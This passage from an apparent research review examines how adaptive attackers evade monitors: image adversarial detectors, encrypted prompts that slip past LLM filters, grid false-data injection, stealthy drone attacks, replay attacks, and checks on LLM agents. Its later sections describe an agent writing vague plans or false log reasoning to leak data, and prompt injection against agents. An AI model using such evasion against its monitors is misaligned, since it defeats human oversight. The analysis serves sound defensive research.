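| ImageNet | Feature squeezing | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

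Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which overstates some cases, since the one implied by Yu and colleagues' detector is only two points ahead. Many of the designers had tested only attacks that ignored their detector, and Tramèr read those results as claims about all attacks. This probably applies to NIC, whose designers measured their informed attack in L2 rather than L-infinity. For NIC, the test mainly shows that its high detection rates against attacks that ignore it cannot also hold against informed attacks, unless its designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

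Some adaptive tests look just as doubtful. Raghuram and colleagues used informed attacks and reported good detection on MNIST within an L2 distance of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could flag without also flagging natural images.

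Passing the test is weak evidence that a check will withstand an adaptive attack. The noise check passed because its implied accuracy of 66% was below the best classifier's 79%, but an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to zero.

### How the claims look beside current records

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of these claims might no longer look remarkable. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists a best robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. The model with that score dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it in first place.

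The 75.28% robust accuracy that Bunzel reports is for a variant of the same model with an extra processing step, tested against a standard set of attacks. RobustBench also lists a result for an attack that accounts for the extra step by approximating its gradient. This attack lowers the variant's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the step.

NIC's CIFAR-10 results would still imply a record 96% robust accuracy at 2/255. The leading model on RobustBench classifies only 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy can't exceed that at any distance, though a model trained specifically for such small changes might do better. The generative classifier's results imply 80% robust accuracy at 13/255, which beats today's record even though the changes are more than 50% larger than those used to measure that record.

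These records are likely to rise slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading model, estimated how robust accuracy grows with computing power and data. On that estimate, matching human accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then used for AI. People scored only about 90%, because the original label no longer fitted roughly a tenth of the altered images. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a slow classifier that outperforms people at 8/255.

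### Certified detectors

Certified defences can be compared more reliably, because their guarantees do not depend on how good the test attacks were. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 and under the L-infinity norm.

| Detector's distance | Certified detector | Classifier's distance | Certified classifier |
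|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The results match to within two percentage points, as expected if detection only doubles the distance a defense can tolerate. Tramèr warns that the theorem means less here, because a slow classifier could easily get better certificates than a fast one by checking every possible change. The close match is therefore suggestive and could partly be luck.

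In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues later gave the certified detector several "abstain" classes instead of one. Simply adding the classes did not work well, so they trained the network to use all of them. They report a better balance between ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods achieved.

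### Where the theorem stops

Tramèr's definition doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting altered images, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejections are often disruptive. If a driverless car rejects a speed-limit sign because of a speck of dirt, a person may have to take over. They tested a published detector on MNIST that rejected only 1.82% of natural digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 0.4. For 99.3% of the test digits, some change no larger than 0.02 made it reject, so an attacker could use such changes to flood the operator with false alarms.

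Chen and colleagues therefore require the detector to answer correctly when the change is smaller than αε, and allow it to reject only beyond that. For problems with two classes, they show how to build such a detector from a classifier. With the best choice of settings, their result requires the classifier to be robust at a distance of

(1 + α)ε/2.

If α is 0, the detector may reject any altered image, and the formula gives Tramèr's ε/2. If α is 0.5, the classifier must be robust at three quarters of the detector's distance. If α is 1, rejection doesn't help. Chen and colleagues prove that no construction can do better on every kind of data. A monitor that operators would tolerate therefore gains less than the full factor of two.

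The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks have no such measure. For example, an attacker might stick a patch on an object, and researchers usually measure a patch by the area it covers. If the attacker adds a 5-by-5-pixel patch to one corner of a CIFAR-10 image and then another to the opposite corner, each patch covers 25 pixels, but the smallest single patch that covers both changes is the whole image of 1,024 pixels. The two steps add up to only 50 pixels, so this measure violates the triangle inequality and the proof fails.

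The theorem also does not apply to attackers who are not limited to small changes. For example, someone who writes a prompt for a language model does not start from a harmless prompt and stay close to it.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, removed the limit on the size of the change. They compare detection with mitigation, in which the defender may replace the model's answer with a better one as well as flag the input. For classification, they prove that if either defence is possible then so is the other, and this time the construction is efficient. A mitigator can be turned into a detector by raising the alarm whenever its answer differs from the model's. Since a classification problem has only one correct answer, the model must be wrong if it disagrees with a mitigator that is right.

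The comparison fails when a question has many good answers, as most questions put to a language model do, because two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every correct answer in the task is a harder question. An attacker feeds the model its own answers until they reach a question that is too hard for the model, and encryption hides the difficulty from the detector. A defender who does some extra work on the question can still answer it. The result assumes that three advanced cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal only their conclusion, and signatures that nobody can forge.

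### Cryptographic limits on filters

Cryptography can also make a harmful prompt indistinguishable from an innocent one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that examine a language model's prompts or outputs without access to its internals. Its main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model it protects, as a practical filter would.

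The attack relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the t squarings one after another, and more processors don't help. The attacker chooses t so that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

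The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose each word from the likely ones, so the attacker gives a simple language model this string instead and has it write an innocent-looking prompt. The target model works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter receives a prompt with the same statistics as an innocent one, so any invariant it has time to check will hold.

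Ball and colleagues prove three more results of this kind. In the table, a "practical filter" is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input length.

| What the filter reads | Unproved assumption | Filters that fail | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model | The model decodes and solves the puzzle |
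| Prompts | One-way functions exist | Any practical filter | The model shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | Any practical filter | The model holds the secret half of a published key |
| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any practical filter, even one slower than the model | Only solving the puzzle reveals the harm |

The weakest of these assumptions is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

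The theorems' special conditions matter more than their assumptions. Each theorem shows that there is some model no such filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem is contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw once considered theoretical. But an ordinary model has no routine for decoding its prompts and solving puzzles, so the theorems do not show that filters fail on the models people use. The theorems are more worrying if the model cooperates with the attacker or someone has tampered with it. They also leave open whether a monitor that reads the model's weights or activations could do better.

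A filter cannot enforce some rules perfectly, however much time it has. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no procedure can predict what every program will do. Every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes, although these may be so rare in practice that the filter is still useful.

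Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can sometimes enforce what a filter cannot. If it observes each action of a running program and can stop the program in time, it can block a file deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict whether the program ever will.

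## What if the attacker cannot write or predict everything that is compared?

The attackers in the image studies could change any pixel, and the monitors computed both sides of every comparison from those pixels. Operators of physical equipment can do better, because a power grid or a drone obeys physical laws that no attacker can change, and some of its sensors may be out of the attacker's reach.

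### Readings that agree on the wrong answer

The control room of a power grid collects readings from its meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid. In a common simplified model, the readings are

z = Hx + e,

where x lists the n unknown quantities (voltage angles at points in the grid), z lists the m readings, and e is meter noise. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, so the readings partly duplicate one another.

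The control room finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then compares the actual readings with those that x̂ would produce. The invariant is that the two nearly agree:

‖z − Hx̂‖ ≤ τ.

The quantity on the left is the residual. Engineers choose τ based on the meters' known noise to give an acceptable false positive rate. They had also developed methods for several faulty meters with related errors, but all of these methods used the same test to detect a problem.

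Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can change the estimate without changing the residual at all. The attacker picks any false shift c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fit estimate is a fixed linear function of the readings, x̂ = Gz, with GH equal to the identity matrix, because readings that fit some state perfectly must give back that state. The new estimate is therefore

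G(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The false readings match those the grid would have produced if its state had shifted by c. Feature matching works the same way on images, but on the grid the match is exact and the attacker can make the shift as large as they like.

For example, suppose three equally reliable meters measure the same quantity and all read 10. H is then a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average reading. The alarm threshold is 1.

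| Readings | Estimate | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0 | No |
| 15, 15, 10 | 13.3 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 11.2, 11.2, 10 | 10.8 | 1.0 | No |
| 11.2, 10, 10 | 10.4 | 1.0 | No |

An attacker who controls all three meters can add the same amount to each reading, whether 5 or 500, and the readings will still agree. If the operator protects the third meter, adding 5 to the other two gives a residual of about 4.1, which sets off the alarm.

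The attacker can still do some damage. Adding d to two meters gives a residual of d√(2/3) and moves the estimate by 2d/3. The residual reaches the threshold of 1 when d is about 1.22, by which point the estimate has moved by about 0.8. Protecting a second meter halves this hidden error to about 0.4, while doubling the threshold doubles it. A longer version of the paper, published under the same title (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), proves in general that where no exact attack exists, the largest hidden error is proportional to the part of the tolerance not used up by ordinary noise.

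### Which meters need protection

An attacker who cannot touch the protected meters needs a shift c that leaves their readings unchanged. If H_P contains the rows of H for those meters, the attacker needs

H_P c = 0 with c ≠ 0.

No such c exists if the protected meters are enough to determine the whole state. The operator therefore has to protect at least n meters, chosen so that their readings determine all n unknowns. If fewer are protected, an attacker who controls the rest has more than m − n meters, which Liu and colleagues prove is always enough for an exact attack. In the example n is 1, so one protected meter is enough.

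Whether an exact attack is possible depends heavily on which meters the attacker can compromise. One standard test grid has 300 connection points, 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, so protecting 299 well-chosen meters, 27% of the total, would rule out exact attacks. But when Liu and colleagues let the attacker compromise a random 40% of the meters, an exact attack almost always existed, even though the other 60% were out of reach. An attacker who could choose which meters to compromise could usually change one chosen quantity by a chosen amount by compromising ten.

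The attacker also needs to know the current H, which changes whenever engineers take equipment out for maintenance or a line fails. Suppose such a change makes the third meter in the example read twice the quantity, so the true readings are 10, 10 and 20. An attacker who still adds 5 to each meter produces 15, 15 and 25. The best estimate is then 13.3 and the residual is 2.9, which sets off the alarm. Liu and colleagues note that H is normally available only inside well-guarded control centres. They also caution that their simplified model is less accurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd that the residual test misses.

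### Staying within a vehicle's tolerance

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, used the physics of drones and ground rovers as an invariant. They sent each vehicle on 20 missions and used the recordings to fit equations that predict how it will move:

x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du.

Here x is the vehicle's current state, u is its target, x′ is its next state, and y is a predicted measurement such as its angle of tilt. The monitor runs these equations while the vehicle operates and averages the squared difference between predicted and measured values over a few seconds, so that a brief gust does not set off the alarm. For one four-rotor drone, the limit was an average squared error of 91 over 2.6 seconds, equivalent to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees in its sideways tilt.

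In tests on 11 real and simulated vehicles, the monitor raised no false alarms on normal missions and caught every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. The attacks corrupted sensor readings, motor signals or control settings, but none was designed to satisfy the invariant. Choi and colleagues accepted that an attacker might imitate a vehicle's normal motion, but expected this to be difficult because the attacker would have to know the vehicle's physics, its control program and the commands it was following at the time.

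A year later, *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) presented attacks designed to stay within the tolerance. Their longer 2020 paper, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, describes tests on eight vehicles, three of them real. The attacker replaces some of the vehicle's software libraries with malicious copies. This attacker is in a much stronger position than the outsiders Choi and colleagues had in mind, who might disturb a sensor with loud noise or fake GPS signals. Code on the vehicle can read the target angle at every moment, so the attacker has the commands that an outsider would lack.

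Recordings of five to seven missions were enough to learn the vehicle's equations, and the attacker could work out the tolerance from them. The malicious code then adds a false value to the sensor readings and keeps its own running total of the error the monitor will measure. It stops when the total reaches the limit and starts again when the monitor resets its total at the end of each time window.

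These attacks pushed vehicles 8 to 15 metres off course on missions of 35 to 50 metres. In simulation, a drone went up to 160 metres off course on a 5-kilometre flight. A second kind of attack held back sensor data for short periods and made missions 30% to 68% longer. A third was timed for a drone's switch to landing, when the equations predict poorly and the tolerance has to be wide. It crashed a light drone in four flights out of five and a heavier one in two out of five.

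The damage an attack can do depends on the tolerances, most of which Dash and colleagues calculated themselves. When they simulated a rover with a much tighter limit that Choi and colleagues had published, the attack moved it only 4 metres off course over 50 metres. An operator cannot tighten the limit indefinitely, because wind and sensor noise also cause errors. Dash and colleagues suggest using a different tolerance for each phase of flight and varying the length of the time window. *PID-Piper*, a later paper by Dash, Li and colleagues, describes a system that concentrates on keeping the vehicle flying during an attack. The system completed 83% of missions under attack, compared with 13% for an earlier recovery method.

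### Comparing an agent's decisions with sensor evidence

A grid operator protects some meters so that the attacker cannot write all the readings. A monitor can get a similar advantage by comparing two kinds of evidence that reach it by different routes. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that schedule industrial maintenance. Such an agent reads repair manuals and sensor data, then issues work orders. A separate neural network uses the sensor data to estimate how many more operating cycles a machine will last. An attacker can plant instructions in a manual or alter the sensor readings slightly to make the estimate wrong.

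ConfGuard's first check concerns the agent's decision. It turns the estimate into a range and applies a fixed rule:

- If the top of the range is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now.
- If the bottom is above 60 cycles, it needs nothing.
- In all other cases, it needs an inspection.

ConfGuard rejects any work order whose urgency differs from the urgency set by the rule. In one example, a planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance for a machine with an estimate of 70 cycles and a range of 42 to 98. The agent reports the estimate truthfully, so a check on that number would find nothing wrong. ConfGuard rejects the order because the rule calls for an inspection.

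The second check, which the designers call a physics clock, tests the estimate itself. A machine's remaining life does not rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The clock uses the last 30 estimates it accepted to predict the current one, and raises an alarm if the new estimate is too far above or below that prediction.

ConfGuard's design assumes channel separation, meaning that an attack through either the text or the sensors leaves the other unchanged and cannot alter the estimator, the rule, the thresholds or the monitor's code. Under this assumption, an attacker who plants text can persuade the agent of anything but cannot change the range that ConfGuard checks the agent's decision against.

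Arunkumar and colleagues tested the checks on simulated jet engine data, with a small open language model as the agent. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Protection | Text attack | Sensor attack | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the agent's instructions | 29% | 54% | 67% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Physics clock only | 26% | 8% | 9% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% | 12% |

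Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the 0% success rate for text attacks follows from the design. They count a text attack as successful only if it changes the urgency, and the check rejects every such change. The test shows only that the software applied the rule correctly in 300 cases. Text attacks that changed something else, such as a part number, succeeded 16% of the time with both checks and 18% without them.

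Using the decision check alone made sensor attacks more successful. The false sensor evidence indicated urgent maintenance, but in 102 of 300 cases the agent cautiously ordered an inspection, which did no harm. The check rejected these orders for breaking the rule and had the agent try again with the urgency that matched the false evidence. A monitor that compares two things enforces agreement between them, so it helps an attack succeed when the attacker controls the reference.

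The clock protects the reference. Arunkumar and colleagues compared this defence with three other defences against sensor attacks that make a healthy machine appear to need urgent repair. The informed attacker in the table knows the defence and has one attempt.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Informed attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test for unusual readings | 0% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training of the estimator | 3.7% | 48.5% |
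| Limit on the estimator's uncertainty | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Physics clock | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical test did best against the fixed attack but then failed half the time, much as the image detectors did. Its score isn't tied to the machine's remaining life, so an attacker can change the estimate of that life a lot while the score stays normal. The clock limits the estimate itself, which is what the attacker is trying to change. The clock sent 2.7% of harmless cases to a person for review.

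A patient attacker did much better. Each estimate the clock accepts becomes part of the history used to judge the next one, so an attacker can lower the estimate a little at a time. Making a healthy machine appear to be failing takes at least four steps, and an idealised attacker of this kind succeeded in 63.8% of healthy cases. Tightening the tolerance hardly helped. In a version of the clock with a shorter history, a tighter tolerance raised the share of harmless cases sent for review from 3% to 16.5% but reduced the attacker's success only from 86.8% to 77.5%.

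Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's success rate from 63.8% to 48.0%. With 50 cycles between inspections, the history was so out of date that the attacker did slightly better than before. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a full repair needs a reference the attacker cannot write, such as the result of a human inspection.

If one attacker controls both the text and the sensors, channel separation no longer holds, and the agent's decision and the rule can agree on the wrong answer. In the test of this case, the attack succeeded only 12% of the time, but it used a fixed sensor disturbance that was not designed to pass the clock, along with text that explained the odd readings as an instrument fault. An informed attacker with both channels can do at least as well as one with only the sensors by leaving the text unchanged, so the patient attack's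 63.8% is the more relevant figure.

Attackers can also set off the alarm on purpose. A disturbance designed to trip the clock sent 96.1% of cases to a person. Chen and colleagues feared this kind of flooding from image detectors that reject too readily, and ConfGuard has no defence against it.

### A secret signal in the controls

An operator may have no protected sensor. In a replay attack, the attacker records a plant's readings during normal operation and plays them back while sending the plant harmful commands. The recorded readings obey every physical law because a real plant produced them. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) points out that the attacker needs no detailed knowledge of the plant or its control program. The Stuxnet malware replayed normal readings to operators at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran while it damaged the centrifuges.

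The defence is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and the monitor checks that the readings respond to it. Suppose a controller tosses a coin every minute and turns a pump up by 1 for heads or down by 1 for tails, and the pressure reading moves by the same amount. A recording replayed from yesterday reflects yesterday's tosses, so it has an even chance of matching today's toss in any one minute, but only about a one in a million chance of matching for 20 minutes in a row.

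Real readings are noisy, and practical schemes usually draw the signal from a bell curve, as *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes. In a simplified plant that responds at once, let w_k be the watermark at time k, with variance U, and let g be the size of the plant's response to it. The monitor subtracts the response it expects, g·w_k, and for live readings only noise of variance σ² remains. A recording made T steps earlier contains the response to the old watermark, so what remains is

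noise + g·w_{k−T} − g·w_k,

which has variance σ² + 2g²U. If σ and g are both 1 and U is 0.1, replaying the recording raises the variance by 20%, and the monitor needs several hundred readings to be confident of the difference. A stronger watermark would reveal the attack sooner, but it also disturbs the plant more.

Much of the research concerns this trade-off. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) find the best balance for a plant whose exact behaviour the operator must learn while running it. The *Co-Design* paper chooses the watermark and the control program together instead of adding one to an existing controller. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the random signal from delayed estimates of the plant's state, aiming to improve both detection and control.

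Operators can avoid disturbing the plant by marking the sensor readings before transmission and removing the mark on arrival. But *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* warns that this may fail if the attacker can access the readings before they are marked.

A watermark in the commands has weaknesses too. An attacker who knows g and can read each w_k as the controller sends it can calculate the right response and add it to the recording. An attacker can also add a false shift to the live readings instead of replacing them. The readings then still contain the plant's real response to the watermark, so the monitor has to rely on its other checks to detect the shift.

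### A secret is more than randomness

The dropout check on images also used fresh random numbers, and attackers beat it by averaging. The difference is whether the attacker needs to know the numbers. Write r for the defender's random numbers and s(x, r) for the disagreement that the monitor measures. Dropout failed because a single altered image x gave

s(x, r) ≤ τ for nearly every r.

NIC's random choice among detectors has the same weakness.

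With the coin-toss watermark, the attacker has to send a reading of +1 after heads and −1 after tails. Sending the average, 0, is wrong by 1 every time. If the tolerance is below 1, no fixed reading passes for both results, so the attacker has to know the toss or guess it.

If the tolerance is 1 or more, a reading of 0 passes whether the coin lands heads or tails. The attacker then doesn't need to know the secret toss, so the watermark protects no better than dropout did. A defender who has to use a watermark smaller than the noise can recover the advantage by checking many readings together, because genuine readings rise and fall with the tosses and the attacker's zeros do not.

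Dropout's random draws were a legitimate secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard. But a useful secret must also determine which answer is correct and stay hidden until the attacker has committed to one. The malicious code that Dash and colleagues put on drones would beat a watermark, because it could read the commands before forging the sensor data.

Choi and colleagues proposed a secret test for vehicles but did not try it. The vehicle would occasionally switch to different control settings and make a few manoeuvres, and an attacker who did not know the new settings would forge the wrong motion. They suggested choosing the settings in advance, so an attacker who recorded enough tests could learn the whole set and recognise each one when it came up again. New random settings for every test would leave the attacker nothing to reuse.

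## Does checking an AI agent's actions against its plan stop an agent that knows of the check?

An AI agent often writes the plan it is checked against, so it may be better placed to evade the check than the malicious code on a drone, which could only read the commands. How much the check can stop depends on who writes the reference, which is the text or rule that the monitor compares the agent's actions with.

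| Who writes the reference | Example | How an agent could make a harmful action agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A plan, or the reasoning it writes before acting | Write the reference to suit the action |
| The user | "Send Priya the sales figures" | Use whatever the request leaves open |
| An operator or lawmaker, as a fixed rule | No marketing email without recorded consent | Act where no rule applies, or disguise the facts the rule depends on |

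Real monitors often combine these. For example, the monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* compares each reasoning step with both the user's original problem and the model's earlier steps.

### A plan that the agent wrote

An action that matches an agent's plan shows only that the two agree, because the agent produced both. Likewise, an expense claim that matches the employee's own diary doesn't show that the trip took place. A mismatch is still worth an alarm, since it can reveal that the agent has lost track of its task or started following someone else's instructions partway through.

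Write A(p) for the set of actions that the monitor accepts under plan p. An agent that wants to take a harmful action h needs a plan p such that

h ∈ A(p).

If nobody reviews the plan, the agent can always do h and pass the check by submitting a plan that describes h. It is then like the attacker who controls all three meters on the power grid and can make them agree on any value.

Defenders can reply that a specific plan leaves the agent no good option, because a reviewer will see the harmful step if it is in the plan, and the monitor will block it if it is not.

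Suppose a manager asks an email agent to send out the quarterly sales figures, and the agent is trying to leak them to a competitor. The table compares two plans it might write.

| Action | Plan: "email the figures to priya@firm.example" | Plan: "email the figures to relevant people" |
|---|---|---|
| Email the figures to Priya | Passes | Passes |
| Email them to Priya and a colleague who also needs them | Flagged, a false alarm | Passes |
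| Email them to an unfamiliar outside address | Flagged | Depends on whom the monitor considers relevant |
| Email Priya the figures and the customer list | Passes if the monitor compares only recipients | Passes if the monitor compares only recipients |

If the plan names a recipient, the monitor can check whether the agent is sending to exactly that address, so the agent can reach the competitor only by putting the competitor's address in the plan. The monitor has to judge who is relevant if the plan says "relevant people" instead, and the agent can influence that judgement by describing the competitor as an outside auditor.

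The reply is right about the recipient, but only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan. If the plan names an address at an unfamiliar firm, the manager may not know whether it belongs to the auditor. A list of approved recipients would remove this doubt, but the agent's plan would then add little, because the monitor could compare the email with the list directly.

A specific plan also restricts the agent only on the details it includes, as the customer list shows. Similarly, ConfGuard's decision check covered a work order's urgency but not details such as part numbers.

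Honest agents often can't write such specific plans. A programming agent may not know which file to edit until it has read the failing test, so its operator has to let it revise the plan. But an agent that can revise its plan freely can add a harmful step just before taking it. If someone has to approve each revision, a firm with 500 agents that each revise their plans 20 times a day has 10,000 revisions to read every day.

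A plan check is more useful against an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or email (prompt injection). If the agent writes its plan before it reads any outside text, the outsider cannot influence the plan. A planted instruction to forward the figures elsewhere then fails the check if the plan names Priya's address, but it might pass if the plan says only to email "relevant people". Designers should still be cautious about relying on this protection, because attacks adapted to specific defences have broken many published defences against prompt injection.

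### The user's request as the reference

An agent cannot rewrite the user's request if the monitor receives it directly from the user. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) describe such a monitor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. It logs the agent's actions, its written reasoning, and the data it exchanges with the outside world. Before a risky action runs, a language model reads the recent log alongside the user's task and judges whether the action is harmful.

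Auditing every action takes a lot of resources, so simple rules select which actions to audit. One rule might match a single risky command, and another might match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The monitor flags the agent after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

The design assumes that nobody can alter existing log entries. The monitor stores the log in a separate environment, where the agent can add entries but cannot read, change or delete earlier ones. This makes the log much more reliable about what the agent did than about why. If the agent emails a competitor, the log will contain that email whatever the agent writes about it, but it will also contain any false statement the agent adds, such as that the competitor is an auditor. Zhang and colleagues accept that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning.

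The monitor's test set had 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs from a public set of workplace tasks.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Average audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Audit of selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Audit of selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

Some of these detections came from a safety filter run by the company that supplied the auditing model. The filter refused to process some of the logs, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the tuned monitor caught, 14 were counted only because of a refusal. Without those 14, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

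The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned monitor missed. In five of these, the rules had not selected the action that mattered. Two of the five involved clicks in a web browser. Nobody could alter the log, but it recorded each click by the number of the page element and not by the words on the button, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked.

None of these runs tests the monitor against an agent that knows about it, because the recorded agents had no such monitor to evade. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulations with several agents working together. In one, a compromised agent tried to get another to destroy a data store by presenting the command as routine maintenance. The monitor caught all ten attacks in each simulation and flagged none of the ten harmless runs. But the harmless runs did not include legitimate sensitive operations, which are the cases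 most easily confused with attacks. The team leaves attackers who know about the monitor to future work.

The request may also be a poor standard for checking actions. If the manager writes "send the figures to whoever needs them", the agent has to decide who that is, and the monitor again has to judge relevance. If the user wants something harmful, an action can match the request and still do harm, so the monitor needs another standard to protect anyone besides the user.

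### Rules from outside the conversation

A fixed rule applies regardless of what the user asks for or what the agent plans. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) turns four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into such rules. Its monitor, C-Trace, records each message and tool use, labels it with the kinds of personal data it carries and the purposes it serves, and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

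| Principle | Condition that C-Trace checks | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An earlier event records consent for each purpose that requires it | Consent bypass, such as marketing without permission |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose is on a declared list | Purpose laundering, such as passing support data to an analytics system |
| Data minimisation | A tool receives only data needed for its purpose | Over-collection, such as asking for a date of birth to make a refund |
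| Right to erasure | After a person's data has been erased, no event discloses that person's identity | Post-erasure recall, such as reading back a deleted address |

The third condition, for example, is

C(e) ⊆ ⋃ necessary(π), taken over all π in Π(e),

where necessary(π) is the set of data that purpose π needs. If customer support needs an email address and an order number, a support request that also carries a date of birth breaks the rule.

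Several of these conditions depend on earlier events, so it matters who can record those events. If a user tells the agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," C-Trace treats the message as ordinary text. Only the application's consent form can create a consent event, so neither the user nor the agent can satisfy the rule by claiming that consent was given. The form gives C-Trace a separate channel, as independent sensors do for ConfGuard.

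Kahani and colleagues ran 400 attack dialogues against each of four agents, for shopping, air travel, medicine and banking. They had the agents carry out requests without refusing, so any protection came from the monitor. The table shows how often attacks on the shopping agent succeeded when the dialogues opened with prompts from public collections. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in individual messages but keeps no history.

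| Attack | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent bypass | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Purpose laundering | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Over-collection | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Post-erasure recall | 96% | 96% | 0% |

Presidio did well only against over-collection, which a tool can often recognise from a single message. C-Trace stopped every attack on all four agents without blocking any harmless dialogue, provided it labelled the data in each event correctly.

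A separate program, the oracle, decided whether each attack had succeeded, but it used the same event log and policy as the monitor and applied much the same tests as the rules. The 0% therefore shows mainly that the rules worked as written, as it did for text attacks on ConfGuard. As a further check, the team gave a language model the text of the law and had it judge a sample of 251 violations. Its judgments matched the oracle's in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of consent cases, partly because people can reasonably disagree about when the law requires consent.

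C-Trace's weak point is labelling, where it has to work out from free text what personal data an event contains. When Kahani and colleagues made it miss each kind of data at random 10% of the time, up to 12% of attacks succeeded. At a 50% miss rate, up to 60% succeeded. When they added false labels 10% of the time, C-Trace flagged up to 16% of harmless dialogues.

Random errors are a poor model of the errors an adversary can cause. If an event contains two kinds of data and the monitor independently misses each one 10% of the time, it misses both only 1% of the time. An attacker who knew how the labelling worked would look for wording that made the monitor miss both every time. The team tested attack prompts that were fixed in advance and left attackers who revise their prompts after each block to future work.

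Purpose laundering never succeeded, even at the highest error rate, but only because the simulated errors did not affect purposes. A better reason to expect the purpose rule to hold up is that the operator assigns a purpose to each tool in advance, so an agent that uses the marketing tool cannot relabel its action as customer support. The rule is hardest to evade where it depends on information that the agent doesn't write.

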